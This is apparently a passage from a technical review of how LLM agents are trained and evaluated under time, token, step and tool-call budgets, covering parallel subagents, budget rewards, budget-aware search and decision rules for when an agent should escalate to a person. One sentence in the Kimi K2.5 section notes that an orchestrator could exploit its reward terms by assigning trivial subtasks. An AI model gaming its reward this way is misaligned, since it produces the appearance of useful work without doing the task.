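Anyone who counts the tokens and tool calls in a transcript will get the same numbers, but elapsed time also depends on the hardware, the network and how many other requests the server is handling. During training, a cluster may be generating hundreds of attempts at once, so two attempts that do the same work can take different amounts of time and receive different rewards.

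The group comparison can magnify such accidents. Suppose four correct attempts make the same calls and differ only in wording, and that they take 58, 60, 60 and 62 seconds because of server load. ToolOrchestra's rescaling gives them time scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Nothing else separates them, so with a weight of 0.8 their rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are

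58 seconds: +1.41; 60 seconds: 0; 62 seconds: −1.41.

Training reinforces the wording of the luckiest attempt. Su and colleagues discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, but this group would be kept because rescaling stretches a four-second gap over the full range, giving a standard deviation of 0.28. This luck averages out over many groups, though it makes small real time savings harder to learn. An advantage of rescaling is that the scores don't change if a busy server doubles every elapsed time in the group.

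Ma and colleagues chose the sine curve so that small differences in time near the limit would barely affect the reward. This works just before the limit, but just after it the reward falls from 1 to 0. If an agent aims to finish at 95% of the time limit and its time varies with a standard deviation of 10% of the limit, it will be late in about 31% of runs. If it aims for 80%, it will be late in about 2%, and a correct answer at 80% still earns 0.98. Training with variable timing should therefore teach the agent to leave a safety margin, but a margin learned on a crowded cluster would be larger than necessary on a fast, steady service.

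Some of this variation is harmless. An agent that sees from the timer that the server is slow can shorten its plan, and it should earn a higher reward than one that doesn't adjust. Only delays that the agent can neither foresee nor react to are pure luck. Ma and colleagues deliberately add variation so that the model learns to work at different speeds. Their timer multiplies the real time by a coefficient and adds a random amount. They don't test how much this variation contributes to their results.

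Researchers can avoid much of the noise by replacing the clock with something they control.

| Training signal | What it captures | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time | Everything the user waits for | It changes with load and hardware, and researchers must really wait for slow tools |
| Simulated time | Set durations for writing and for each tool | It is only as good as the assumed durations |
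| Counts of steps or tokens | Work that anyone can recount from the transcript | A one-second search counts the same as a five-minute test |

ToolOrchestra uses measured time. The text games simulate delays, so researchers don't have to wait when an agent uses a 50-second tool. For most training, simulated time looks like the best compromise, provided that developers draw the durations from logs of the real tools, including slow days, and test the finished agent in real time.

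### Length as a stand-in for time

In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used tokens to represent time. They gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems, each with a budget of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and a sentence about how urgent the answer was. An answer earned 1 if it was correct and within budget, and 0 otherwise, a rule Lamb and colleagues call Gate. For comparison, they trained the same model for correctness alone, with every answer cut off at 8,000 tokens.

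| Result | Untrained | Correctness only | Correct and within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct within 1,000 tokens | 0% | 28.4% | 73.3% |
| Correct at any length, when asked for 1,000 | 40.7% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| Average tokens, when asked for 1,000 | 7,554 | 1,892 | 421 |
| Correct within 8,000 tokens | 22.8% | 79.5% | 78.4% |
| Average tokens, when asked for 8,000 | 8,977 | 2,413 | 1,409 |

The budgeted reward lowered accuracy by about two points and made the model stay within budget far more often. With 8,000 tokens available, the model still used only 1,409 on average, although Gate gives no extra reward for a short answer within budget. The model probably carried over habits from the tight budgets. Since these problems involved no tools, tokens were a fair measure of time at a constant writing speed. The result provides little evidence about an agent that spends most of its time waiting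 for a test suite.

In a much simpler experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues tested what happens when thinking takes no time in training but does take time in use. A small learning program chose among five levels of deliberation before each task, with slower levels more likely to succeed. The program trained as if deliberation were instantaneous chose the slowest level 93.6% of the time. Once deliberation took time, it missed 79.0% of deadlines and succeeded on 16.1% of tasks. A program trained with realistic delays chose the slowest level 21.2% of the time, missed no deadlines and succeeded on 46.7% of tasks.

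Some delay comes from the software around the model, and changing the reward will not remove it. Li and colleagues gave an AI office assistant a long document to write while urgent emails arrived. When the software showed it new emails only after it finished a unit of writing, it missed the deadlines for 53.3% of them. When the software could interrupt the writing, this fell to 31.0%.

### Work done side by side

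Adding up the time of every turn assumes that turns follow one another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can instead act as an orchestrator, which splits a task among subagents that work at the same time. Elapsed time then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of work in which each part must wait for the one before it. *Kimi K2.5* divides a run into stages and counts

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

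Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch two subagents, each subagent takes 10 steps, and the orchestrator takes one more step to combine their results. The critical steps are

(1 + 10) + (1 + 0) = 12.

If the subagents ran one after the other, the count would be 22, with the same tokens read and written. If they ran in parallel but one took 18 steps and the other 2, the total work would be unchanged but the critical steps would rise to 20.

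Moonshot limits critical steps during training, so an orchestrator that does everything in sequence runs out of steps on large tasks. But the count leaves out work that subagents duplicate in parallel. A third subagent that repeated the first one's ten steps would leave the count at 12 but raise the bill by almost half.

The limit alone doesn't ensure that the model discovers parallel work. An untrained orchestrator coordinates subagents badly, so it tends to fall back on working alone, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The failure resembles call-count collapse, since a model that never launches subagents gets no evidence that they would help. The reward therefore has three parts:

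λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subagents that finish their subtasks) + task outcome.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for trying parallel work. Alone, it would encourage the model to launch many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. An orchestrator could still exploit both terms by assigning trivial subtasks. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces the terms' weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, which leaves only the task outcome and the limit on critical steps. By then the model has experience of parallel work and can judge by results when to use it. Moonshot also keeps the subagents fixed and trains only the orchestrator, because otherwise a wrong final answer could count against a subagent that had done its part correctly.

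The main test of speed used WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web. The group of agents reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its advantage grew as the quality target rose. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* announcement describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps, and says this reduces elapsed time by "up to" 4.5 times. The two reductions match only if steps take about equally long, so 4.5 is better read as a maximum than as the speed-up a user should expect.

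Quality rose as well, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. A single agent that discarded its old history when it ran out of room reached 74.9% on BrowseComp, so fresh histories, rather than parallel work, may account for much of the gain there. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats Moonshot's figures for scale, up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, as company claims that have not been independently reproduced.

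### More agents, more speed?

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including downloading files, finding the causes of software failures and writing long surveys. All ten drew on the same pool of subagents. It measured the average number of subagents running at once, and the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took.

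Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but gained no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of agents, since subagents that wait for one another or repeat each other's work save little time. Kimi K2.5 also ranked ninth of the ten models in average accuracy, at 32.8%, while GPT-5.4 led with 50.5%. Unlike in Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator could not use tools itself, and its subagents were other companies' models. Kimi K2.5's skill at running parallel agents may not transfer well to an unfamiliar set-up.

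A large gain in time from running subagents in parallel does not prove that the user gets an answer sooner. If ten subagents each run the same one-minute search, they finish in one minute instead of the ten it would take in sequence, a tenfold gain, but a single agent would also have finished in one minute by running the search once. To show a real speed-up, a test has to compare the group with a good single agent on the same task, as Moonshot did on WideSearch.

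Useful parallel work often uses extra tokens too, because the orchestrator starts it before knowing whether it will be needed. Suppose an answer lies in one of five sources, each equally likely, and searching a source takes ten steps. An agent that searches them in turn and stops when it finds the answer needs 30 steps on average. Five subagents that all run to the end use 50 steps, but the user waits for only ten. If a step takes 20 seconds and costs 5 cents, the user pays an extra dollar to save 400 seconds, which is worthwhile if the user values that time at more than $9 an hour. To choose correctly, the agent needs a price for both tokens and critical steps, because a reward that penalises only critical steps would favour the five subagents whatever they cost, and one that penalises only tokens would never favour them.

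## How does a budget change what an agent achieves?

Penalizing an agent for the tokens, calls or time it uses makes it use less, but a user who sets a budget also wants to know how many tasks the agent will still solve. That depends partly on what the limit covers. A per-turn cap limits what the agent may use in each turn, whereas an episode budget lets the agent divide one allowance among all its turns.

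### Equal caps and shared budgets

Suppose an agent has to repair a program in ten turns and may write 5,000 tokens. In the first turn it has to work out why the tests fail, which takes 1,800 tokens. Each of the other nine turns is an edit or a test run and takes 250. The job needs

1,800 + 9 × 250 = 4,050 tokens,

so a shared budget of 5,000 covers it with 950 to spare. If the developer instead divides the 5,000 tokens into equal caps of 500, the diagnosis stops at less than a third of the length it needs, while the other nine turns leave 2,250 tokens unused. The agent could carry on with the diagnosis in later turns, but it would then take four turns instead of one and leave six for the nine edits and tests. Raising every cap to 1,800 would make room for the diagnosis, but it would also let the agent write 18,000 tokens in all.

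A shared budget has the opposite risk, that an early turn uses tokens later turns need. An agent that writes 4,500 tokens in the first turn has 500 left for the remaining nine turns, which together need 2,250. A cap of, say, 2,500 tokens on each turn would prevent this and still leave room for the diagnosis, so a developer may well want both limits.

Experiments that vary only the per-turn cap are hard to find. In *RCR-Router* (2025), a small network sets an allowance of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for each agent in a team at each round of work, based on the agent's role, the stage of the task and recent usage. The network's reward is the quality of the team's result minus penalties for tokens and delay. But the allowance limits the text an agent receives from the team's shared memory, not the text it writes, so the experiment can't show whether a planning turn needs more tokens for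 reasoning.

*Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests giving some questions more reasoning tokens than others. A small network reads the model's internal activations and predicts how likely the model is to answer correctly if its reasoning stops early. The software then gives more tokens to the questions where they should help most. This beat an equal split when the average was 16 to 96 reasoning tokens per question, but did worse at larger averages. Once most questions have enough tokens, an equal split does little harm, but a wrong prediction can still leave a question with too few. If an agent's turns behave like separate questions, sharing a budget across them should help most when the budget is small.

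### An experiment with stated budgets

Lamb and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to divide an episode's budget itself. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as a music service or a payment app. They trained separate agents for budgets of generated tokens, API calls and steps (turns). Other agents trained with a budget of turns on BabyAI, a grid world described in text, where an agent sees only a small area in front of it and chooses moves to find and carry objects and open doors.

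To choose the AppWorld budgets, Lamb and colleagues first trained an agent for success alone and recorded how many steps it took in each run. They set the six training budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of those step counts. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps, so at the tightest budget an agent had to finish in about as few steps as the success-only agent took in its shortest runs. Unlike CARE-PO, which sets its budget according to the task, they drew budgets independently of the task, so some hard tasks probably came with a budget that no agent could have met.

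They measured both success within budget and natural compliance, which is the share of runs that end within budget when no cutoff is enforced. Natural compliance means little on its own, because an agent that gives up immediately always complies. On AppWorld's standard test set, each score at a given budget is based on 672 attempts, four at each of 168 tasks not used in training.

The untrained models did badly, although their prompts contained the same information about the budget. Given 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of the tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Given token budgets, the larger model stayed within them in fewer than half of its attempts. Training for success alone improved results, but the agent used about the same amount whatever its budget and often exceeded it. The better budget rewards raised both compliance and success within budget above both baselines.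 Stating the budget in the prompt evidently had little effect until training rewarded the agent for staying within it.

The experiment doesn't compare a shared budget with equal per-turn caps. The larger model had a thinking allowance of 768 tokens and the smaller one 512. This allowance seems to have applied to each turn, and Lamb and colleagues never varied it. When the agent had a token budget (896 to 3,904 tokens for the larger model), they also prompted it to name an allowance for each turn before starting it. In effect, the agent set its own per-turn caps and could revise them as the budget ran down.

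### Which rewards worked best

Lamb and colleagues compared the ten budget-dependent rewards across eight settings: three AppWorld resources and BabyAI turns, each at two model sizes. At every budget, they identified the reward with the highest success within budget and measured how far each of the others fell short. They averaged these gaps within each setting and then across the eight.

| Reward | Average gap to the best, in points | Share of budgets where it was best | Share where it came within 2 points |
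|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Truncation | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

Gate came second although it is among the simplest of the ten. Lamb and colleagues call this surprising, but Gate has an advantage because its reward is the same as the test's measure, 1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else. Under Linear-Mag with a budget of 10, a success after 11 steps earns 0.95 in training but counts as a failure in the test. Linear-Cost also penalises steps within the budget, so the agent has a reason to finish with room to spare. This probably explains much of the ten-point difference between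 the two.

Dual ranked first by combining Linear-Mag and Rate, two rewards that did poorly alone. Linear-Mag provides a signal even when every attempt in a group goes over budget, which Rate does not. Rate adds a clear difference between a run that just meets the budget and one that just misses it. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg exceeded their budgets, they generally did so by comparatively little, so a penalty that grows with the overrun was not necessary to keep overruns small.

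Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance and was the sole best method at 16.1% of budgets, more often than Gate. At other budgets it fell further behind the best method than Gate did, probably because it gives the agent a reason to stop early. An agent with a 30% chance of finishing within budget and a 50% chance of overrunning does best to continue under Gate but to stop under Gate-Neg. If software ends the run at the limit, the agent cannot overrun, so stopping early only loses runs that would have succeeded. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommend Gate-Neg where nothing outside the model enforces the budget, although no method achieved perfect compliance.

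Gate lets training attempts continue past the budget, which seems to have helped. Its average gap was less than half that of truncation, which stops attempts at the limit, and Gate came close to the best result about twice as often. A likely reason is that only Gate can suppress what the agent does after the limit. The extra turns take computing time, though. On a budget of 10 steps, an attempt by the larger model could run to 40 before the software stopped it.

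The order near the top of the table is uncertain. Most results come from one training run per reward and setting, and Lamb and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the ranking. They repeated two of the rewards twice more on the larger model with step budgets. The three Linear-Mag agents differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets, and the three Sigmoid-Gate agents by a few points. If chance moves a reward's score by three points in each setting, its average over eight settings still varies by

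3 / √8 ≈ 1.1 points,

which is more than the 0.41 that separates Dual from Gate. Linear-Mag's last place is safer, since Sigmoid-Gate stayed ahead of it at most tight and intermediate budgets in the repeated runs. Scores also rose at many budgets when training continued from 120 updates to 200, so the ranking may partly reflect which rewards teach fastest.

### How the agents saved steps

Agents trained with step budgets learned to put several API calls into one block of code, which counts as a single step. The larger agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained for success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget.

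All of these agents' prompts included the same advice to combine independent calls, so training affected whether they followed it. The untrained model made 1.45 calls per step on a budget of 15, so training for success alone made the agent combine calls less often. This is plausible because short blocks of code make errors easier to catch, and a reward for success alone does not penalize extra turns. The general instructions in the prompt also asked for small pieces of code. Lamb and colleagues never tested the reward without the advice, so their results reflect the combined effect of the prompt and the training.

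Batching saves tokens as well as steps, because the model rereads its history less often. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each call with its result takes 2,000. If the model makes twenty calls one at a time and then answers, it reads 441,000 tokens in total. If it makes the same calls in pairs, it reads 231,000. Batching doesn't reduce the number of calls, though, and each one still costs money if the app charges for use. Each of these agents manages only one resource, so an agent trained with a step budget may save turns while making as many calls as before. Its thinking tokens also don't count against its budget.

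Batching also means acting without seeing the results in between. In one BabyAI level, an agent had seven turns to open two doors. It estimated that it needed at most five turns, sent the seven moves needed to reach the second door as one block, and finished in four turns. In that game, an unrecognised move cancels the block and still uses up the turn, so a mistake in a longer block wastes more moves.

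How much an agent can save depends on the resource. Under step and token budgets, the agents generally used more when the budget was larger and when the task was harder. Under API-call budgets, their use rose sharply with difficulty but changed little with the size of the budget. A likely reason is that a task requires a certain number of calls however the agent arranges them, whereas the agent can shorten its reasoning or combine turns.

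On AppWorld, the training carried over to budgets the agents had never seen. Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model with 10 to 29 steps and tested it with 4 to 36, and the better rewards kept their advantage. They also kept it on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some of which used unfamiliar apps. On these tasks, the larger model continued to solve more as its budget rose beyond 29 steps. The BabyAI experiments did not test unseen budgets because they used the same six budgets in training and testing.

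The agents also did better than both baselines on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. They received no further training for its 3,116 scenarios, which Lamb and colleagues ran with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. This shows only a narrow kind of transfer, because Lamb and colleagues had changed ASTRA's interface so that agents wrote Python, as on AppWorld, and had reused the prompt for step budgets. The experiments also cover only two sizes of one model family, in simulated environments where calls never slow down or change in price.

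### Budgets without training

A developer can also state a budget to an agent that has never trained with one. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents separate budgets for searching the web and for opening pages. Software stopped the agent when either budget ran out. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the BrowseComp questions.

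| Agent | Allowance per tool | Correct | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| Shown its remaining budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Tripling the search limit from 10 to 30 changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. With a limit of 100, the plain agent used only about 14 searches, because it usually decided that it had found the answer or could get no further. Accuracy rose to 12.6% at that limit, but the rise is hard to interpret because the agent averaged only half a search more than it did with a limit of 30, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs.

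The agent in the last row saw how much of each allowance it had used and how much remained. It matched the accuracy that the plain agent reached with the largest allowance, while spending 31% less money. On the same allowance, it spent more than the plain agent and solved more questions. With 100 uses of each tool, the display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three collections of questions. The display came with a short guide on how to use the tools at different levels of remaining budget, which may account for some of the gain.

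These results seem to conflict with those of Lamb and colleagues, whose untrained models were shown their remaining budget and still did badly. But Liu and colleagues used much larger models, and their search agents stopped with most of their budget unused, so a reminder that they had more could help, whereas the AppWorld agents failed to finish in time. Because software enforced the limit in the search experiments, they don't establish whether displaying the remaining budget would by itself have kept an agent within it.

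Liu and colleagues then built a system called BATS around the display. It first separates a question's clues into those that can suggest candidate answers and those that are better for checking them, and it keeps a tree-shaped plan. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against every condition in the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues on the same path or starts on another. Before continuing or switching, it replaces the history with a summary, so later turns also use fewer tokens. With 100 uses of each tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%.

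About half of that gain came from continuing to work after a first answer had passed the check. When the system stopped at that answer, it scored 18.7%. Removing the planning stage from this shorter version lowered the score to 17.0%, removing the check lowered it to 15.4%, and removing both lowered it to 14.6%. BATS therefore gains accuracy partly by using budget that the plain agent leaves unspent. Liu and colleagues also ran the plain agent repeatedly until its budget ran out and took the most common answer. On 200 of the questions, BATS was more accurate than this method for the same number of calls and for the same money. Newer agents score far higher on BrowseComp (Kimi K2.5 scores 78.4%), so the comparison helps explain the effect of budgets but is little guide to what current agents can do.

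BATS relies on the model to judge for itself what the remaining budget allows. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built the judgment into a formula instead. Their method, Budget-Aware Value Tree Search, keeps several partly explored lines of search as branches of a tree. After each step the same model acts as a critic and scores how much progress the step made. A step without progress leads the agent to try something different, and enough progress leads it to write an answer. The software chooses the next branch to extend with a probability proportional to

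V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's value and r is the share of the budget that remains. If calls and tokens run down at different rates, r is the smaller share.

Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget left (r = 1), the agent extends the better branch 67% of the time. This rises to 80% with half the budget left and 97% with a fifth left. The agent explores while it has enough budget to recover from mistakes, then concentrates on its best branch.

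Li and colleagues compared the tree search with running independent attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. They averaged results over four sets of questions that require combining several facts. With a 20-billion-parameter open model and five tool calls, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions correctly. Independent attempts answered 19.4% correctly with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the tree search reached 38.6% with five calls, while independent attempts stayed at about 29% even with twenty.

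Part of the tree search's advantage at the smallest budget may simply come from how unfinished runs are handled. When the tree search runs out of budget without an answer, the software makes the model write one from its best branch. The independent attempts count only if they finish, and some may not have finished within five calls and 2,000 tokens. The budget also covers only calls and output tokens, so it leaves out the history that the model rereads whenever it acts as critic.

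The clearest evidence that the formula itself helps comes from a test in which Li and colleagues added one component at a time, with a budget of ten calls. Independent attempts scored 26.8%. A tree that chose branches at random scored 21.5%, because it spread the small budget over poor branches. Adding the critic's scores raised this to 30.9%, and making the formula depend on the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

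They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the search reaches an answer with any required probability if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that some path makes measurable progress at every step, and it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The bound is also far too loose to guide a budget of five or twenty calls. If the path takes K steps and every extension has at least a probability p of choosing the next one, the number of extensions M that guarantees an answer with probability 1 − ε is

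M ≥ (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε)) / p.

With ten branches whose values range from 0.1 to 1, p is at most 0.01. M is then more than 1,300 for a three-step path and a 95% guarantee.

Li and colleagues compared their search method only with independent attempts, so it is unclear whether it would beat a model trained with budgets. The two methods could also be combined. Training makes the agent use fewer resources and adds no computation at each use. The search chooses among several lines of work, but it has to run the critic every time.

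### When more steps stop helping

A larger budget helps only while the agent has something useful left to do. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 538 desktop software tasks, including image editing, video production and 3D modelling. They allowed Kimi K2.6 up to 300 steps and counted how many tasks it had solved by each point.

| Steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 25 | 17.0% |
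| 100 | 34.3% |
| 150 | 34.9% |
| 181 | 35.7% |

Steps 26 to 100 added 17.3 percentage points to the success rate, while steps 101 to 181 added 1.4. The model solved nothing further after step 200. The size of the late gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues also report 13 additional successes after step 100, which would be 2.4 points if they counted all 538 tasks, or 3.4 if they counted only the 386 without user interaction. On any of these figures, the later steps produced far fewer successes than the earlier ones.

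Wang and colleagues gave every run the same large allowance and noted when each success arrived, so the figures don't show what the agent would achieve if it knew it had only 25 steps. An agent that can plan around a limit, like those that Lamb and colleagues trained, might solve more than 17.0% in 25 steps by taking shorter routes, or it might hurry and do worse.

A single limit for all tasks also affects the hard ones most. Kimi K2.6 averaged 31 steps on tasks with one simple operation, 49 on tasks that combined a few operations and 78 on long professional workflows. A 50-step limit would interrupt few of the simple tasks and probably most of the long workflows. The overall success rate can hide this effect because the agent solves only 21.6% of the long workflows to begin with, compared with 41.0% of the tasks that combine a few operations.

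When continuing a long run no longer produces successes, a fresh attempt may use the remaining budget better. On a subset of the tasks without user interaction, Kimi K2.6 solved 28.7% in one attempt and 45.6% in at least one of six attempts. This gain is much larger than any the model made by continuing past step 100, but to benefit from it, the user needs a way to tell which of the six attempts worked.

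## When should an agent stop or ask instead of going on?

At each turn an agent can continue with another call or more reasoning, answer with what it has, give up, or escalate the decision to a person. A budget limits how long the agent may continue, but it doesn't determine which of the other three the agent should choose, or whether it should choose one before the budget runs out. The agent can use decision theory to make these choices if it can assign a loss to each option and estimate its own chance of being right.

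### The price of a question

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice and has the right amount with probability p. Let L be the cost of an error and A the cost of asking a person, including the person's time and the delay. If the agent acts alone, errors cost it (1 − p) × L on average. If it asks someone who always knows the answer, it pays A and makes no error. It should therefore escalate when

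(1 − p) × L > A, which is the same as p < 1 − A/L.

If a question costs $5 and an error costs $50, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is below 1 − 5/50 = 90%. At 80% confidence, acting without asking costs $10 on average, twice the price of the question. At 95%, it costs $2.50, so asking would waste money.

The threshold depends on what an error costs. The table keeps the question at $5.

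| Cost of an error | The agent should act alone above |
|---|---|
| $5 or less | any confidence |
| $10 | 50% |
| $50 | 90% |
| $500 | 99% |
| $5,000 | 99.9% |

An agent that used the 90% threshold for everything would do badly at both ends of this table. At 85% confidence, it would spend $5 on a question to avoid an expected loss of $1.50 on a $10 error. At 95% confidence, it would skip the question and accept an expected loss of $250 on a $5,000 error. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, argue that fixed thresholds need tuning for each task and that other methods ignore the stakes. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

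People make mistakes too. If the person is right with probability q, asking costs A + (1 − q) × L, and the agent should escalate when

p < q − A/L.

When q is 95%, the threshold for the $50 error falls from 90% to 85%. The threshold can't exceed 95%, however costly the error, because an agent that is more reliable than the person gains nothing by asking.

To include giving up, split the $50 into its parts. Say that a correct payment is worth $20 and a wrong one does $30 of damage, and that the person is again always right. Then the choices are worth

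answer: 20p − 30(1 − p) = 50p − 30; ask: 20 − 5 = 15; give up: 0.

The agent should still answer alone when it is more than 90% sure, and ask when it is less sure. If nobody is available, it should answer when it is more than 60% sure and otherwise abandon the task. If a question costs more than the $20 the task is worth, the agent should never ask, even when the alternative is to abandon the task.

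The rule is older than language models. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, traces it to classifiers with a reject option, which may decline to answer, and cites a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Such a classifier should reject a case when its probability of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, which is 0.1 in the invoice example. Later researchers, including Madras et al. (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), developed learning to defer, which trains the model together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. This helps when the expert's reliability varies. If a radiologist is right about one kind of scan only 70% of the time, a model that is right about them 80% of the time should keep those scans, although 80% might be too low for any other kind.

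A question is also worth asking only if the reply could change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the agent's best choice after the reply, minus the value of its best choice now, minus the burden of asking. If the agent would pay an invoice whatever the person said, asking burdens the person without improving the outcome. Requests for permission are an exception, because an agent that is certain of the amount may still lack the authority to pay it, and the reply then changes what it is allowed to do.

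### The value of one more call

The agent can apply the same reasoning to tool calls. Another call is worth making only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. Zeng and colleagues used this comparison to explain tool overuse. A call that doesn't raise the agent's average confidence can still bring a gain by helping the agent choose better between answering and asking.

Suppose the agent is 60% confident of the invoice amount. Acting alone would cost $20 on average, so it should ask for $5. But a database lookup costs only 50 cents. With probability 0.6 the result raises the agent's confidence to 95%, and with probability 0.4 it lowers it to 7.5%. The average is still 60%. After a good result the agent answers, at an expected cost of $2.50, and after a bad one it asks. The plan costs

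0.50 + 0.6 × 2.50 + 0.4 × 5 = $4.00,

a dollar less than asking at once, because the lookup usually makes the question unnecessary.

Mathematicians call these optimal stopping problems. At each step, a decision-maker either stops and takes the best available action or spends money or time on another observation. When the number of steps is limited, the standard solution works backwards. It finds the best choice at the last step, uses the value of that choice to decide whether to continue one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start. Looking only one call ahead takes much less computation but can make the agent stop too soon.

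Suppose the amount depends on a price in the contract and a quantity in the delivery record, and each lookup costs $1. Either document alone leaves the agent at 60%, but with both it reaches 95%.

| Plan | Lookups | Question or expected error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Ask now | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| One lookup, then ask | $1 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Two lookups, then answer | $2 | $2.50 | $4.50 |

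An agent that looks only one call ahead calculates that a lookup would raise the total from $5 to $6, so it asks at once, which costs 50 cents more than the best plan. The mistake is more expensive if a question costs $20 because the only person who knows the answer is travelling. The first lookup still appears useless, so the agent stops with an expected cost of $20 instead of $4.50. Questions, like lookups, can be useful only in pairs. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values each question as if the agent will act immediately after the reply, so it would undervalue the first question of such a pair.

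Looking at options separately does work in one well-known case, Weitzman's Pandora's box problem of 1979. A searcher pays to open boxes with independent prizes and keeps only the best prize. Each box has a reservation value, which is the value of the prize the searcher would already need to hold for opening the box to break even. A $1 search with a 10% chance of finding something worth $50 has a reservation value of $40, because a 10% chance of gaining another $10 is worth $1. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation value first and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation values of all the unopened boxes. The contract and the delivery record don't fit this model, because neither has value without the other.

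*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with tools that are useful only together. Before an agent starts work, the software decides how many tools to give it from the top of a list ranked by relevance. The value of a selection is 1 if it contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each tool selected. Adding one more tool therefore raises the value only if it completes the set. The paper's method, CAM-DF, trains a small classifier to compare stopping now with the best longer selection.

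Take a charge of 0.12 per tool and a task that requires the tools ranked first, second and fourth. The payoffs are

2 tools: −0.24; 3 tools: −0.36; 4 tools: 0.52; 5 tools: 0.40.

Comparing two tools only with three would give the label "stop". CAM-DF instead compares the −0.24 at two tools with the 0.52 at four, which gives the label "continue". The gap of 0.76 is also that example's weight in training. At four tools the correct label is "stop", with a weight of only 0.12, so stopping two tools short counts more than six times as much as using one too many.

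On 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, CAM-DF earned an average payoff of 0.400. A method that predicted whether the current selection was sufficient, and stopped above a threshold, earned 0.352. A simple threshold on the relevance scores earned 0.376, and the difference from CAM-DF was not statistically clear. The best possible cut-off for each task would have earned 0.513. On telecoms tasks with unequal costs, CAM-DF earned −0.001, so it did no better than selecting no tools, which can't score below zero.

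Feng and colleagues also ran an agent live on the retail tasks. It succeeded on 67% of them when it had access to an average of 4.4 of the seven tools for reading data, and on 58% when it had access to all seven. The test was too small to show that the difference was real or to rule out that restricting access does some harm. CAM-DF makes its whole selection before any tool runs, so it can't change the selection in response to an unexpected result.

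### A threshold that changes during the run

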